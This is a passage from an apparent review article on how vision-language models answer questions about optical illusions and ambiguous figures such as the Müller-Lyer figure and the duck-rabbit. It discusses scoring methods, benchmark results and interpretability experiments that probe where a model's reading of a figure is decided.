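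A simple count of illusion answers would be misleading. A prompt that states that the lines are equal and then asks which one looks longer "even so" invites the model to name a line. A model that always names the top line would then seem to have the illusion whenever the tails are on top. Watanabe therefore calculated a score called $D$ for the two-sided illusions. It leaves out "same" and gives the share of the remaining answers that name the side people would choose:

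$$D=\frac{n_{\text{illusion side}}}{n_{\text{illusion side}}+n_{\text{other side}}}.$$

The counts combine genuine and reversed pictures. For example, a model might name a line for 100 genuine pictures with the tails on top and 100 reversed ones with the tails at the bottom.

| Model's behaviour | Genuine: top / bottom | Reversed: top / bottom | Illusion side | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "top" | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 + 0 | 0.50 |
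| "Top" 70% of the time | 70 / 30 | 70 / 30 | 70 + 30 | 0.50 |
| Always the line with tails | 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 | 100 + 100 | 1.00 |
| Usually the line with tails, but favours "top" | 95 / 5 | 45 / 55 | 95 + 55 | 0.75 |

A $D$ of 0.5 means the inducers had no overall effect on which side the model named, and a $D$ near zero means it consistently chose the opposite side from people. A preference for "top" cancels out because it adds illusion answers on the genuine pictures and removes the same number on the reversed ones. The cancellation is exact only if the model names a side equally often for both kinds of picture. If the model in the first row answered "same" to 80 of the reversed pictures, its $D$ would be 100/120, or 0.83, without any illusion.

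$D$ also doesn't measure how strong an illusion is. A model that answers "same" 90% of the time and follows the inducers in the remaining 10% scores 1.00.

For the yes-or-no illusions, Watanabe compared pictures with and without the illusion:

$$\Delta=p(\text{illusion answer}\mid\text{genuine or reversed})-p(\text{illusion answer}\mid\text{control}).$$

In the Hering figure, lines radiating from a point make two straight lines seem to bow. Sonnet with thinking scored 0.93 on this figure with the neutral wording, because it called the lines bent in nearly all the illusion pictures and in almost none of the controls.

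$\Delta$ is weaker evidence than $D$. Without its radiating lines, a Hering figure no longer looks like a famous illusion, so a model that answers from memory would also give different answers to the illusion and its control. Reversal is a better test because both versions are equally recognisable but have opposite answers.

### A large gap between fact and appearance

The physical question and the appearance questions produced very different answers. Watanabe calls an effect "stimulus-driven" if the 95% confidence interval lies above 0.5 for $D$, with at least 10% of answers naming a side, or above zero for $\Delta$. The table's last column shows how many of the 25 illusions had such an effect after the prompt had stated the truth.

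| Setting | Illusion answers, physical question | Illusion answers, truth stated | D, neutral | D, truth stated | Stimulus-driven illusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, no thinking | 13% | 71% | 0.54 | 0.55 | 6 |
| Haiku, thinking | 3% | 81% | 0.79 | 0.77 | 14 |
| Sonnet, no thinking | 0.4% | 89% | 0.72 | 0.81 | 13 |
| Sonnet, thinking | 0.6% | 87% | 0.81 | 0.85 | 16 |

The models rarely gave the illusion answer when asked about physical fact, but they usually gave it when asked about appearance, even if the prompt had just stated that the two lines were equal. Naming the illusion didn't reduce these answers either. For Sonnet with thinking, the confidence interval around the 0.85 runs from 0.74 to 0.96, so its choice of side clearly depended on the inducers. Its average $\Delta$ was smaller, at 0.33, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.57.

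The averages hide large differences between figures. The next table shows $D$ for some of them after the prompt stated the truth. The colour contrast figure has two identical patches on different backgrounds. The Shepard tables are two table tops with the same outline that seem to have different shapes.

| Figure | Haiku, no thinking | Haiku, thinking | Sonnet, no thinking | Sonnet, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
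| Müller-Lyer | 0.41 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ebbinghaus | 0.64 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Colour contrast | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shepard tables | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Rotating snakes | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Ponzo | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Vertical-horizontal | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With thinking off, Haiku's answers followed the inducers for some figures. It almost always chose the human side for the Shepard tables and the opposite side for colour contrast. Watanabe concludes from the average of 0.55 that the answers didn't follow the inducers, but these opposite results partly cancel in that average.

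Sonnet's score of about 0.50 on the Ponzo figure is odd for such a famous illusion. A model would get that score by naming the same bar whichever way the rails converge. Textbooks usually draw the rails converging upward and describe the upper bar as looking longer. Sonnet may be repeating that description on the reversed pictures, where it is wrong. Watanabe doesn't report which bar the model named, but the released answers would show it.

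### Illusion answers to pictures without an illusion

For four of the yes-or-no figures, the models gave the illusion answer to the control images too, in at least 90% of calls in every setting:

- The *Fraser spiral* is a set of circles made of twisted strands that people see as a spiral. The models also called it a spiral when it had no twist.
- The *Kanizsa triangle* is a triangle suggested by notched discs at its corners. The models also reported a triangle when the notches faced outward.
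- The *Pinna-Brelstaff rings* seem to turn as the viewer moves. The models said the same of rings without the light and dark edges that cause this.
- The *Ouchi pattern* has a central patch that seems to drift against its background. The models also reported movement when the stripes in both areas ran the same way.

These answers probably come from recognising the figure. In a check before the main experiment, summaries of the models' thinking named the illusion and its "typical" answer before the models replied.

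However, the controls don't show that recognition is the only cause. If a model reports motion in every control, it can't report motion more often for the illusion, so $\Delta$ can't rise above zero even if the inducers have an effect of their own. $\Delta$ can also be near zero because models almost never report the effect, with or without the illusion, as happened with the flickering dots in the scintillating grid under the neutral wording.

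The Kanizsa result is harder to interpret because Watanabe collected no human data. Three discs at the corners of a triangle form a triangle of sorts, and some people might say they see one. Neither recognition nor a humanlike effect easily explains why Sonnet reported a triangle more often in the controls than in the real illusion.

Asking which way the rotating snakes turn can reveal more than asking whether they turn. The models said that the snakes rotated in 92% to 100% of controls, which people don't see moving. By itself, this suggests that the models recognized the illusion's familiar design. But when Sonnet with thinking had to name a direction for the illusion, it gave the one predicted by the order of light and dark segments 99% of the time with the neutral wording. Haiku chose the same direction regardless of the order. Sonnet's answer therefore depended on a fairly subtle detail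 of the picture, though it could have read the order of the segments and applied the published rule for which way the snakes turn.

### A false statement and a warning

The false-fact prompt stated that the side opposite the illusion was slightly larger. The models still mostly named the illusion side, with a $D$ between 0.81 and 0.87. Watanabe also tested the same statement on control images, where the false side was random. When Sonnet named a side on these images, it chose the one in the statement 84% of the time, so on illusion pictures it went against a statement that it otherwise tended to accept.

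Haiku without thinking named the *other* side in 69% of its side answers on the controls, apparently treating "even so" as a hint. On illusion pictures the false side is always opposite the illusion, so a tendency to contradict the prompt would produce the illusion answer even if the inducers had no effect. Haiku's $D$ for this wording is therefore much weaker evidence than Sonnet's.

The warning was the only one of the seven appearance wordings that reduced the number of illusion answers. Stating that the lines are equal gives the model more information, but it had no such effect. If the inducers shift what the model detects, a warning shouldn't help more than that statement. The warning probably changed what the question seemed to ask for. A model told not to be fooled may report whether the lines are actually equal, while a model that has just read that they are equal may take "looks"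 to mean how they appear. People could reinterpret the question in the same way, so their answers to all eight wordings would be useful to compare.

### A lasting illusion or a learned description?

There are two main ways to read these results. The models may have a humanlike effect that knowledge doesn't remove, similar to the cognitive impenetrability of human illusions. Or they may have learned how people describe such figures and give that description when asked how a figure looks. Watanabe accepts that the data can't distinguish these explanations.

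Testing a model on new drawings doesn't rule out that it is repeating a learned description of the illusion, because a newly drawn Müller-Lyer figure is still easy to recognise. Reversing the picture doesn't rule this out either, since a learned rule works on both versions. Telling the model the true lengths doesn't help, because textbook descriptions include the fact that the illusion persists after measurement. A model that has learned the full description would therefore still pick the line with the tails as the one that looks longer, just as a person would.

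In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023), GPT models rated how similar pairs of colours, tones, tastes and other stimuli are. Their ratings correlated with people's in every modality and reproduced the colour wheel. The models had learned from language how human perception is organised, without needing to have the perceptions.

Some of Watanabe's results also support the explanation based on learned descriptions. The vision encoder presumably turns the picture into the same numbers whether or not the model writes out its reasoning. Yet thinking moved Haiku's score for colour contrast from 0.01 to 1.00. A fixed distortion in the encoder can't explain this reversal. Haiku may instead have recalled during its reasoning which patch is supposed to look different. Thinking also improved its accuracy on the controls, where the differences were real,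 from 77% to 100%, so it may have made better use of the picture. But that wouldn't explain why it chose the opposite side so consistently without thinking.

Answers to the physical question support the same conclusion. People who can't measure a picture often judge the facts by how it looks and get them wrong, as many of Shinozaki and colleagues' participants did. If inducers distorted Sonnet's comparison as they distort a person's, Sonnet should make such errors too, but it gave the illusion answer less than 1% of the time. Either its comparison isn't distorted, or it corrects the distortion by recalling that the lines are equal, and both possibilities involve knowledge about illusions.

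*Telling Is Not Seeing* (Chen, 2026) provides more direct evidence from three other models. It used data from 256 people who had judged ten types of illusion, with questions such as which red line is longer. The illusion effect is people's error rate when the surroundings mislead minus their error rate when the surroundings help. Chen recreated the pictures and asked each model to give, in one reply, its own answer and its estimate of the percentage of adults who would choose each option. The table gives the models' effects as a share of the human effect.

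| Model | In its own answers | In its estimates of people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 76% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 8% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 85% |

All three models contained a good deal of information about an illusion that barely affected their own answers. Their estimates were also a better guide than their answers to which pictures mislead people. When the prompt told Gemini to answer as a young adult, the illusion's effect on its answers rose from 20% to 84% of the human value, so text alone can make a model give humanlike errors. The same instruction barely changed the other two models' answers.

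Chen asked only the physical question and didn't test Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5. But Opus 5.5 belongs to the same family, and its results fit Watanabe's for that question. Together, the studies make learned descriptions the more likely explanation for most of the figures, though they don't exclude a humanlike effect in some.

A model can also respond to inducers in a way that fits neither reading. In Chen's study, the older Qwen2.5-VL-72B had a Müller-Lyer effect almost exactly as large as people's. Fins pointing in either direction misled people, but only outward fins misled the model. When asked for lengths in pixels, it added about half a pixel for every pixel of outward fin, and moving the fins 24 pixels away from the line removed 82% of the effect. The model was including part of the fins in the line's length. It would get a high $D$, so an effect can be driven by the stimulus without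 being humanlike.

The contrast between judging and seeing isn't always sharp in people either. According to *What visual illusions tell us about underlying neural mechanisms and observer strategies*, people give different answers about a grey patch in shadow when asked to match the light reaching the eye and when asked to match the surface. They judge the surface's shade from the contrast at the shadow's edge, which can feel effortless. So people may also be making an inference when they say how a square "looks", and a model that infers its answer isn't necessarily doing something unlike human vision.

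One-word answers make the two readings harder to separate. Watanabe's models could choose "top", but could not add that the difference was slight or that they were reporting what people usually see.

### The test that earlier models failed

The low error rates on the physical question don't show that newer models have overcome the failures on fake illusions. In every genuine and reversed two-sided picture, the two things are equal, so a model that recites "same" gets the physical question right each time. GPT-4o also did well on pictures like these, and its weakness became clear only when Shinozaki and colleagues tested it on fake illusions.

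Watanabe drew real differences of 10% for 11 of the illusions, but only in control images without the inducers, although the abstract describes them as being in "the same displays". Sonnet and Haiku with thinking chose the larger side in 99% to 100% of calls, so they can detect a difference of this size between plain shapes, but they might not report it when arrowheads or grey circles surround the shapes. In VI-Probe, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model in the same line, got 45% of the altered controls right but only 26% of the altered illusions.

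The wording of the questions also limits the comparison. The 99% to 100% result comes from the neutral question, about which side *looks* larger. Claude 3.5 could also answer that question on the unequal controls from Shinozaki and colleagues, but it usually got the facts wrong. To tell whether Sonnet 5.5 has improved, we would need its answers to the factual questions on controls with real differences. Watanabe used all eight wordings with every picture and released the answers, so this much could be checked without another experiment.

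Chen's pictures come closer to the missing test because they combine inducers with a correct choice between two sides, and Opus 5.5 was hardly ever misled. But the task was to choose the longer line or the larger disc, so the model apparently couldn't answer "same", the stock answer that earlier models gave to fake illusions.

The missing pictures would be easy to make, since Watanabe's code can redraw every figure with different measurements. For example, the line with arrowheads could measure 14 and the line with tails 12. In the earlier worked example with these lengths, the illusion shrinks the apparent difference, but the line with arrowheads still looks longer. A model that repeats the textbook answer would say that the lines are equal and that the one with tails looks longer, and both answers would be wrong. A model with a humanlike illusion would say that the line with arrowheads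 is longer and also looks longer, and would change its answer about appearance only when the real difference became small.

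## Ambiguous figures: which reading people and models report, and how it is chosen

An ambiguous figure has two valid readings, whereas the lines in a Müller-Lyer figure have a true length that a viewer can get wrong. In the duck-rabbit, which the psychologist Joseph Jastrow discussed in 1899, two long shapes can be a duck's open bill or a rabbit's ears. Other well-known ambiguous figures are the Necker cube (a wire cube seen from above or from below), the Rubin vase (a vase or two faces in profile) and a drawing of a woman who looks either young or old. Because preferring one reading is not an error, these figures are a good way to study how a system arrives at an answer when the picture allows two.

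### How people see ambiguous figures

People see one reading at a time. If they keep looking, the other reading replaces it, although the picture has not changed. Each reading of the Necker cube lasts a few seconds, according to *Novel method to measure temporal windows based on eye movements*. In *Spontaneous perceptual reversals are accompanied by systematic changes in pupil size*, Stetza and Kayser (2026) asked 32 people to press a key whenever the cube flipped, over 24 periods of 75 seconds. Reports ranged from fewer than 60 flips to more than 1,200 in that half hour. The researchers excluded three people who reported over 900, because they found a flip every two seconds hard to believe. So even in people, the evidence for switching depends on what they choose to report.

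Some of this variation is inherited. *Top-down influences on ambiguous perception* (Scocchia, Valsecchi and Triesch, 2014) describes a twin study of binocular rivalry, in which each eye sees a different picture and perception alternates between the two. Genes accounted for 52% of the differences in switching rate. Experience also affects switching. The Necker cube flips more often as a session goes on, and telling people about both readings of a figure can make them more likely to switch.

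The Bayesian account offers a simple way to separate the influences on a reading. For the duck-rabbit, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{p(\text{duck}\mid m)}{p(\text{rabbit}\mid m)}=\frac{p(m\mid\text{duck})}{p(m\mid\text{rabbit})}\times\frac{p(\text{duck})}{p(\text{rabbit})},$$

where $m$ is the visual evidence. The ratio after the equals sign measures how much better the evidence fits a duck than a rabbit, and the last ratio is the prior. In an ambiguous figure the evidence fits both about equally well, so a modest expectation can settle the matter. Suppose a hint makes a rabbit ten times as likely as a duck beforehand. If the picture fits both equally, the probability of "rabbit" becomes 91%. If the picture is an ordinary duck that fits "duck" a thousand times better, the same hint leaves "rabbit" at only 1%.

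A strong enough prior can remove the ambiguity altogether. Scocchia and colleagues give the example of a hollow mask, which looks like a normal convex face and doesn't flip when people view it with one eye under diffuse light.

Rotating the duck-rabbit changes both the visual evidence and which animal people report. Context can change what people expect to see. *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* (Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found people are more likely to see the rabbit around Easter. It also cites evidence that the effects of picture and context are partly independent and roughly add up.

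Hsu and Chen (2025), in *Eye-movement patterns for perceiving bistable figures*, found that people look at different parts of the duck-rabbit when they see different animals, and that their gaze moves to another region before the reading changes. Masking the region a person was attending to made their gaze move more and the figure flip more often. But eye movements may not be necessary for a flip. Van Dam and van Ee (2005) trace the dispute to Wilhelm Wundt, who concluded in 1898 that eye movements cause the flips, and to Becher, who reported in 1910 that he could see both readings while keeping his gaze still.

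A word can affect where people look. Rodríguez-Martínez and Giraldo-Aristizábal (2026), in *Analysis of Top-Down Perceptual Modulation Considering Eye Fixations*, showed 34 people an outline of the Toblerone logo, a mountain with a standing bear hidden in it, after a text that said either "bear" or "mountain". Participants looked at some areas mainly after one of the words, while other areas seemed to support both readings. So a verbal hint may change the visual evidence people take in as well as what they expect to see.

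### Why a model's answer isn't a switch

The odds formula doesn't explain why a reading changes while the picture stays the same. In *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images*, Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch (2024) list several proposed causes in people: fatigue in the neurons behind the current reading, random noise, and shifts of attention.

A single answer from a VLM has no counterpart to the way a person's perception switches between readings. In the usual design, the language model writes its whole answer from one fixed set of visual tokens. Asking again may produce the other reading, but Takatsuki and colleagues point out that this could come from random choice among likely words or from a second evaluation of the same tokens. Panagopoulou and colleagues tried to imitate the passage of time by testing many slightly different copies of each picture. This shows how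 stable a model's preference is, but a change in preference between copies is not a switch between readings of the same picture.

A closer comparison would need a model that gathers new visual evidence as it works, for example by cropping or zooming. Takatsuki and colleagues suggest testing DeepEyes, which does this. Until someone runs such a test, researchers can compare models with people only on which reading they report and what changes that report.

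### The first broad comparison

Panagopoulou and colleagues collected 29 ambiguous images and made 121 versions of each by changing the brightness, colour tint, resolution or rotation. They tested 12 models from six families. For each picture, they calculated the probability each model assigned to two labels, such as "a vase" and "two faces", and rescaled the pair to add up to 100%. Averaged across models, the probability was 61% for "duck" and 64% for "two faces". Individual models usually had clear preferences.

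Changes in brightness, tint and resolution had little effect on most models, but rotation had much more. The researchers concluded that wording had the largest effect, which is true of the labels. Replacing them with synonyms raised the duck reading from 61% to 81% and the young-woman reading from 51% to 78%. In a picture of either a grimacing face or a beggar, the face reading rose from 26% to 94%. But the introductory phrase, such as "A photo of" or "I see a", hardly changed the averages, although it affected some individual models.

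The jump from 26% to 94% is probably weak evidence about vision. One of the new labels was "panhandler", which Panagopoulou and colleagues note is a less familiar word. A language model gives rare words a low probability whatever the picture shows, so this method partly measures how common the labels are. The same problem affects their argument that the language model determines the reading. The preferences of two models built on Flan-T5 had a correlation of 0.96, while versions of BLIP-2 trained on the same images and captions but with different language models had correlations of only 0.41 to 0.52. Models that share a language model could agree because they assign high probability to the same labels, even if they process the pictures differently.

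The most extreme edits give better evidence that some preferences don't depend on the picture. When these edits reduced a picture to a single colour, most models kept similar preferences. If nothing of the drawing remained, the words alone must have produced those preferences.

For most figures, the human data come from three students at an American institution, too few to establish what people usually see first. The data are better for the Rubin vase, because Takashima and colleagues had earlier shown eight versions of it to 70 people. Participants favoured the faces when the two profiles differed, and the vase when the faces merged into a continuous background. The models also favoured the faces when the profiles differed, but they did so in two versions with matching profiles as well. They showed no clear preference for the vase in any version where people favoured it.

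Three CLIP models produced exactly the same probabilities, although they differed in patch size or training data. This looks more like a fault in the procedure than a finding, because independently trained networks rarely produce identical outputs. Panagopoulou and colleagues attribute the match to the models' shared architecture.

### A larger benchmark and a change to attention

AmbiBench (2026), by Ma and colleagues, is much larger, with 2,238 ambiguous images. The dataset's description, *AmbiBench Metadata*, lists camouflaged objects, colour illusions and geometric figures as well as ambiguous ones. The reference answer for a figure with two readings can be a pair such as "duck; rabbit". A good answer then has to give both readings, whereas a person sees only one at a time, so this tests something different from a first impression.

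Ma and colleagues also changed how a model uses its attention heads, the small parts of a language model that determine which earlier tokens, including visual ones, feed into the next word. *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning* (Agate, 2026) reports that strengthening certain "perceptual-switch heads" raised the accuracy of InternVL3-2B, a small open model, from 29% to 42%. So the model had some information it normally didn't use. A higher score on such a mixed benchmark doesn't show that anything in the model alternates between readings, even though the name of these heads suggests human switching.

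*Gaze Heads* (2026) found something closer to a moving gaze in a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B. About 100 of its 1,152 heads attend to the part of the image that the model is describing, and their attention shifts as the description moves to another part. Changing where these heads attend can change what the model describes. But the heads select among existing visual tokens, whereas a person who looks elsewhere takes in new detail.

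### Where a duck becomes a rabbit

One drawing shows only which reading a system prefers. A graded series also shows where its preference changes. Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, mixed the numerical representations of "a duck" and "a rabbit" and gave the result to an image generator. With a share $\alpha$ of rabbit in the mixture, they modelled the probability of the answer "rabbit" as

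$$P(\text{rabbit}\mid\alpha)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\alpha-\alpha_0)}}.$$

The boundary $\alpha_0$ is the mixture at which both answers are equally likely, and $\beta$ measures how sharply the answers change there. The researchers showed 300 pictures to people and to eight image classifiers. People's boundary was closer to the even mixture than the classifiers' was. The classifiers tended to answer "rabbit" while the mixture still contained more duck than rabbit, and most of them changed their answers more sharply than people did.

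An even mixture of two descriptions needn't produce a picture that is half duck and half rabbit, so the classifiers' distance from the middle is not in itself an error. The difference between the classifiers and people is more informative, because both judged the same pictures. This difference was smaller for elephants and rabbits. Hu and colleagues don't know whether it comes from the classifiers' training or from the generated images.

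### What changes LLaVA's report

Takatsuki and colleagues made the most thorough study of how a VLM reports an ambiguous figure. They focused on five models of the LLaVA family, all with the same type of CLIP vision encoder, and ran shorter checks on four others. They gave the instruction "List every animal in the image, each in one word" and required the answer to begin with "I see a". They could then read off the probabilities of the next word, which give much more information than the final answer.

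The researchers used a well-known version of the duck-rabbit and, because models may have learned about that drawing, 50 new pictures. An image generator made 100 candidates, each meant to look like a duck in one orientation and a rabbit after a quarter turn. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano checked both views and accepted 50. No people judged the pictures, so it is uncertain how ambiguous they look to people. The researchers also made matching controls that showed a duck and a rabbit side by side, or only one of the two.

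All five LLaVA models preferred the duck in the duck-rabbit drawing, but a slight rotation could make the rabbit more likely. The preferred animal also changed at some angle in 37 to 44 of the 50 new pictures, depending on the model. Some change is unsurprising, since the pictures were built to show different animals at different angles. The controls with two animals showed no such reversal.

The researchers then moved a small red circle across the famous duck-rabbit drawing. The answer "rabbit" became more likely when the circle was near the rabbit's mouth, and "duck" when it was near the duck's bill. These regions roughly matched where people look when they see each animal, according to Hsu and Chen's data. But the effect may depend on the encoder, because CLIP is known to respond to red circles and the pattern was much less clear in Qwen2-VL and InstructBLIP, two of the four models outside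 the LLaVA family.

Verbal hints also changed the answer. Some gave an initial letter ("It starts with 'r'"), and others gave a fact or a context ("It's terrestrial", "It's Easter"). With letter hints, LLaVA-1.5-7B assigned the suggested animal a probability of 0.23 to 0.43 on the ambiguous pictures, but only 0.03 to 0.05 on a plain picture of the other animal. When the picture showed only a rabbit, the letter "d" mostly led to other words starting with "d", such as "deer", "dog" and "donkey".

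This fits the odds formula, in which a prior matters when the evidence is balanced and hardly at all when it isn't. But letter hints are a poor substitute for an expectation about animals, because they restrict the word more than the animal it names. Hints about the animal or the season are a better comparison, and their effects were weaker and varied more between models. Some of these hints seem to work by association alone, since "It's not Easter" didn't reverse the preference for the rabbit that "It's Easter" produced.

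### Why the models name only one animal

Near the point where both animals were equally likely, LLaVA-1.5-7B assigned only about 10% of the probability to answers that named more than one animal. For pictures of a duck beside a rabbit, it assigned such answers at least 98%. So neither the opening "I see a" nor a general tendency to avoid listing things explains why it named only one animal in the ambiguous figures. The statement "There are two animals" raised the share for the ambiguous figures to between 37% and 56% in the two LLaVA-1.5 models, but had little effect on several others.

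Takatsuki and colleagues compare this with people, who are aware of one reading at a time, but the resemblance is only in what they report. A person who has seen both readings can still say that the drawing shows a duck or a rabbit. The drawing also has only one head, so "a duck and a rabbit" would be a strange answer to a request to list every animal. Naming one animal may just follow from treating the drawing as one object.

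The researchers tested this idea by asking how many objects were in the image. All five LLaVA models gave a high probability to "1" for the duck-rabbit and to "2" for the side-by-side controls. They disagreed on the Raven-Bear, in which one animal's shape forms the background of the other.

| Model | Probability of counting one object in the Raven-Bear | Share of probability for naming both animals |
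|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.18 | 51% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.35 | 43% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | 0.60 | 45% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 0.94 | 0% |
| Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 0.84 | 0% |

The models that were confident of a single object never named both animals. This supports the explanation, but evidence from five related models and one picture isn't enough to establish it.

### Inside the language model

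To find out how these answers arise, Takatsuki and colleagues traced the visual tokens through the language model's layers. They used the *logit lens*, which treats a token at an intermediate layer as if it were about to become an output word. For the duck-rabbit, this gave "bird" for tokens from some regions and "rabbit" for others. When the team replaced the tokens for one animal with zeros, the probability of the model reporting that animal fell almost to nothing, which shows that the tokens help produce the answer.

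Both readings stayed in competition until the end. From around the 20th layer on, the scores for "bird" and "rabbit" rose together, and attention to the visual tokens contributed much of the increase. A language model turns its final scores $z$ into probabilities in such a way that

$$\frac{p(\text{bird})}{p(\text{rabbit})}=e^{\,z_{\text{bird}}-z_{\text{rabbit}}}.$$

Rotating the picture or adding the red circle changed how many visual tokens favoured each animal, and the difference between the two animals' final scores broadly tracked those counts. Changing the picture therefore changes the evidence that the language model receives.

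The team expected hints to work by directing the model's attention to different parts of the picture, as words may do in people. To test this, they ran the model with and without a useful hint and copied parts of its internal state from one run into the other. Only about 3% of the hint's effect came from the part that determines which visual tokens the text attends to. Most of the effect passed through the text tokens, from the hint to the position where the answer begins, mainly between layers 15 and 20.

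In the formula above, adding 2.3 to the score for "rabbit" multiplies its odds by ten, whatever the picture shows. If hints act roughly like this, they would often change the reading of an ambiguous picture but barely affect that of a clear one, as happened in the experiments. A verbal hint would then act as a kind of prior, without changing the visual evidence. Takatsuki and colleagues didn't test whether the effects of pictures and words add up in this way, but an experiment combining rotations with hints could.

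To look for a link between counting and naming, they also copied visual tokens, one at a time, from a picture of two animals into the run with the ambiguous picture. A few tokens raised both the score for "2" and the score for continuing the answer with "and". Most of these were not the tokens that favoured "bird" or "rabbit". The result suggests that counting and naming depend on some of the same information. It doesn't show that the model counts and then decides how many animals to name, because a token from a picture of two animals could affect both answers directly. In Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT-8B, some tokens changed the score for "and" but had little effect on the count.

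### Looking for both readings in the vision encoder

Agate asked whether one reading already dominates before the language model receives the image. The study used 83 ambiguous images, mostly from AmbiBench and Panagopoulou and colleagues, and LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B, one of the five models that Takatsuki and colleagues tested.

Agate first collected 40 captions for each image. For 38 images, the model's captions clearly favoured one reading. For ten others, they almost never mentioned either reading. The model described the Necker cube as "a wireframe drawing of a cube" every time. When the question offered the two readings as options, the model chose between them for all ten images, and its answers for the three Necker cubes were split about evenly.

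Agate compares this contrast to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's distinction between *seeing* a picture and *seeing it as* something, which he illustrated with the duck-rabbit. Agate matches an open question to seeing and a choice between two readings to seeing-as, but doesn't claim that the model has either experience. The change in the answers is also less remarkable than it sounds, because "a drawing of a cube" is a good answer to "What is in this image?", and the second question asked for a choice.

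To look inside the encoder, Agate trained a *sparse autoencoder*. The individual numbers in the encoder's vector for a patch have no obvious meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of patterns and rewrites each vector as a sum of a few of them:

$$x\approx b+\sum_{i\in S}a_i d_i.$$

Here $x$ is the encoder's vector for one patch, $b$ is a constant vector, each $d_i$ is a pattern from the dictionary, and $a_i$ is its strength. Agate's dictionary had 65,536 patterns, called features, of which only 32 could be active for any patch. Because so few are active at once, a feature often corresponds to something people can recognise, such as a rabbit's head.

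Agate chose 15 features for each reading of six types of figure, using control images with only one reading, such as ordinary ducks and rabbits. Agate then checked whether both groups of features were active for the ambiguous figures.

| Figure | Images with features for both readings active |
|---|---|
| Duck-rabbit | 12 of 12 |
| Necker cube | 13 of 14 |
| Young/old woman | 7 of 8 |
| Hidden face | 10 of 15 |
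| Faces/vase | 7 of 16 |
| Schröder stairs | 1 of 4 |
| Total | 50 of 69 |

The total of 72% is less impressive than it looks because the threshold was low. The rabbit features counted as active if they exceeded their median level for plain pictures of ducks. Up to half of those duck pictures would pass too, so images with only one reading could score close to 50%. The duck-rabbit, the Necker cube and the woman score well above that level, but the vase and the stairs do not. Agate acknowledges that the study has no comparison with randomly chosen features, which would give a better baseline.

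### Steering the caption

Agate then tried to change the captions by adding the features for one reading to the encoder's output. If $v$ is the average of the 15 rabbit patterns, each patch becomes

$$x'=x+\alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength (here it isn't the share of rabbit in a mixture). Agate tried six strengths from 0.5 to 16, with one caption for each picture at each strength.

At the highest strength, four of the 12 duck-rabbit captions mentioned a rabbit. Without steering, 11 of the 12 had described a duck, so the change is in the expected direction but small. Two captions already mentioned a rabbit at the weakest setting, where chance differences between captions may matter as much as the steering. For the hidden faces, steering raised the number of captions that mentioned the face from three of ten to six. Steering the other way reached five of ten, the same as without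 steering.

None of the seven pictures of the young or old woman produced a caption with either reading, at any strength. The captions changed in other ways, and one mentioned "exaggerated" eyelashes and a feather-like hair accessory. Agate takes this as evidence that the added features reached the language model but didn't lead it to either reading, and concludes that the choice takes place after the vision encoder.

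Other explanations are at least as likely. The added features may represent details that tend to go with age, such as hair and hats, rather than age itself. Agate cites earlier work in which only about 10% to 15% of CLIP's features could reliably steer a model. The question was also open-ended, and unsteered captions of this figure never mentioned the woman's age, so the steering had to change both what the model could tell about her age and whether it mentioned it. Steering the model on the same pictures while asking "Is this a young woman or an old woman?" would separate the two.

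The paper also says that forced answers divide evenly for the woman. By its own count, they did so only for the Necker cubes, and Agate didn't try to steer the answers for those.

### Do the two studies agree on where the choice is made?

They agree that the encoder can pass on evidence for both animals in the duck-rabbit, that the language model produces the final answer from it, and that wording affects the answer through the language model. In LLaVA, this last point follows from the design, because the encoder processes the picture without receiving the question. But it took an experiment to find that hints hardly change which visual tokens the text attends to. LLaVA seems to differ most from people in this respect, since people may look at another part of a picture after reading a word.

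The results from Takatsuki and colleagues don't fully support Agate's conclusion that the choice comes after the encoder. They found that small changes to the picture shift the balance of visual tokens, and that the model's report shifts with it. If the encoder's output is already weighted towards the duck, the language model may only be passing that weighting on. Agate's test can't rule this out, because it checks whether both sets of features exceed a threshold, not which set is stronger. Applying the sparse autoencoder to the duck-rabbit as it rotates would show whether the relative strength of the features predicts the answer.

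Together, the two studies support at most the conclusion that the picture determines how much evidence there is for each reading, and that the wording can determine which one the model reports when the evidence is close. There may be no single place in the model where the reading is chosen.

Both studies examined small open models from 2023 and 2024, and newer models may combine pictures and words differently. In Qwen3-VL-8B, changing the attention of a few heads can change which part of an image the model describes. A hint might therefore have more influence on attention in that model than the 3% that Takatsuki and colleagues measured in LLaVA. A model that can crop the image could also zoom in on the rabbit's mouth after a hint about rabbits.

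## Does the information in the picture reach the answer?

In LLaVA, evidence for both the duck and the rabbit reached the language model. When a model answers that two unequal Ebbinghaus circles are equal, its vision encoder may not have recorded the difference, or the language model may not have used what the encoder recorded.

A vision-language model can miss a size difference because the information never reaches its language model or because the language model doesn't use it. A better image encoder won't fix the second problem, and rewording the prompt won't fix the first unless the new prompt makes the model crop or enlarge the picture. Both problems can produce the same wrong answer, so researchers have looked inside open models to tell which one occurred.

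### Three ways to look inside

The most direct method is to train a *probe*, a very simple classifier, to read the detail from the encoder's output. Probes often average the encoder's vectors for a picture and then weight the resulting numbers, as the York team weighted the responses of monkey cells. Training changes only the probe's weights, not the encoder. If the probe does well on new pictures, the encoder's output contains the information in an accessible form.

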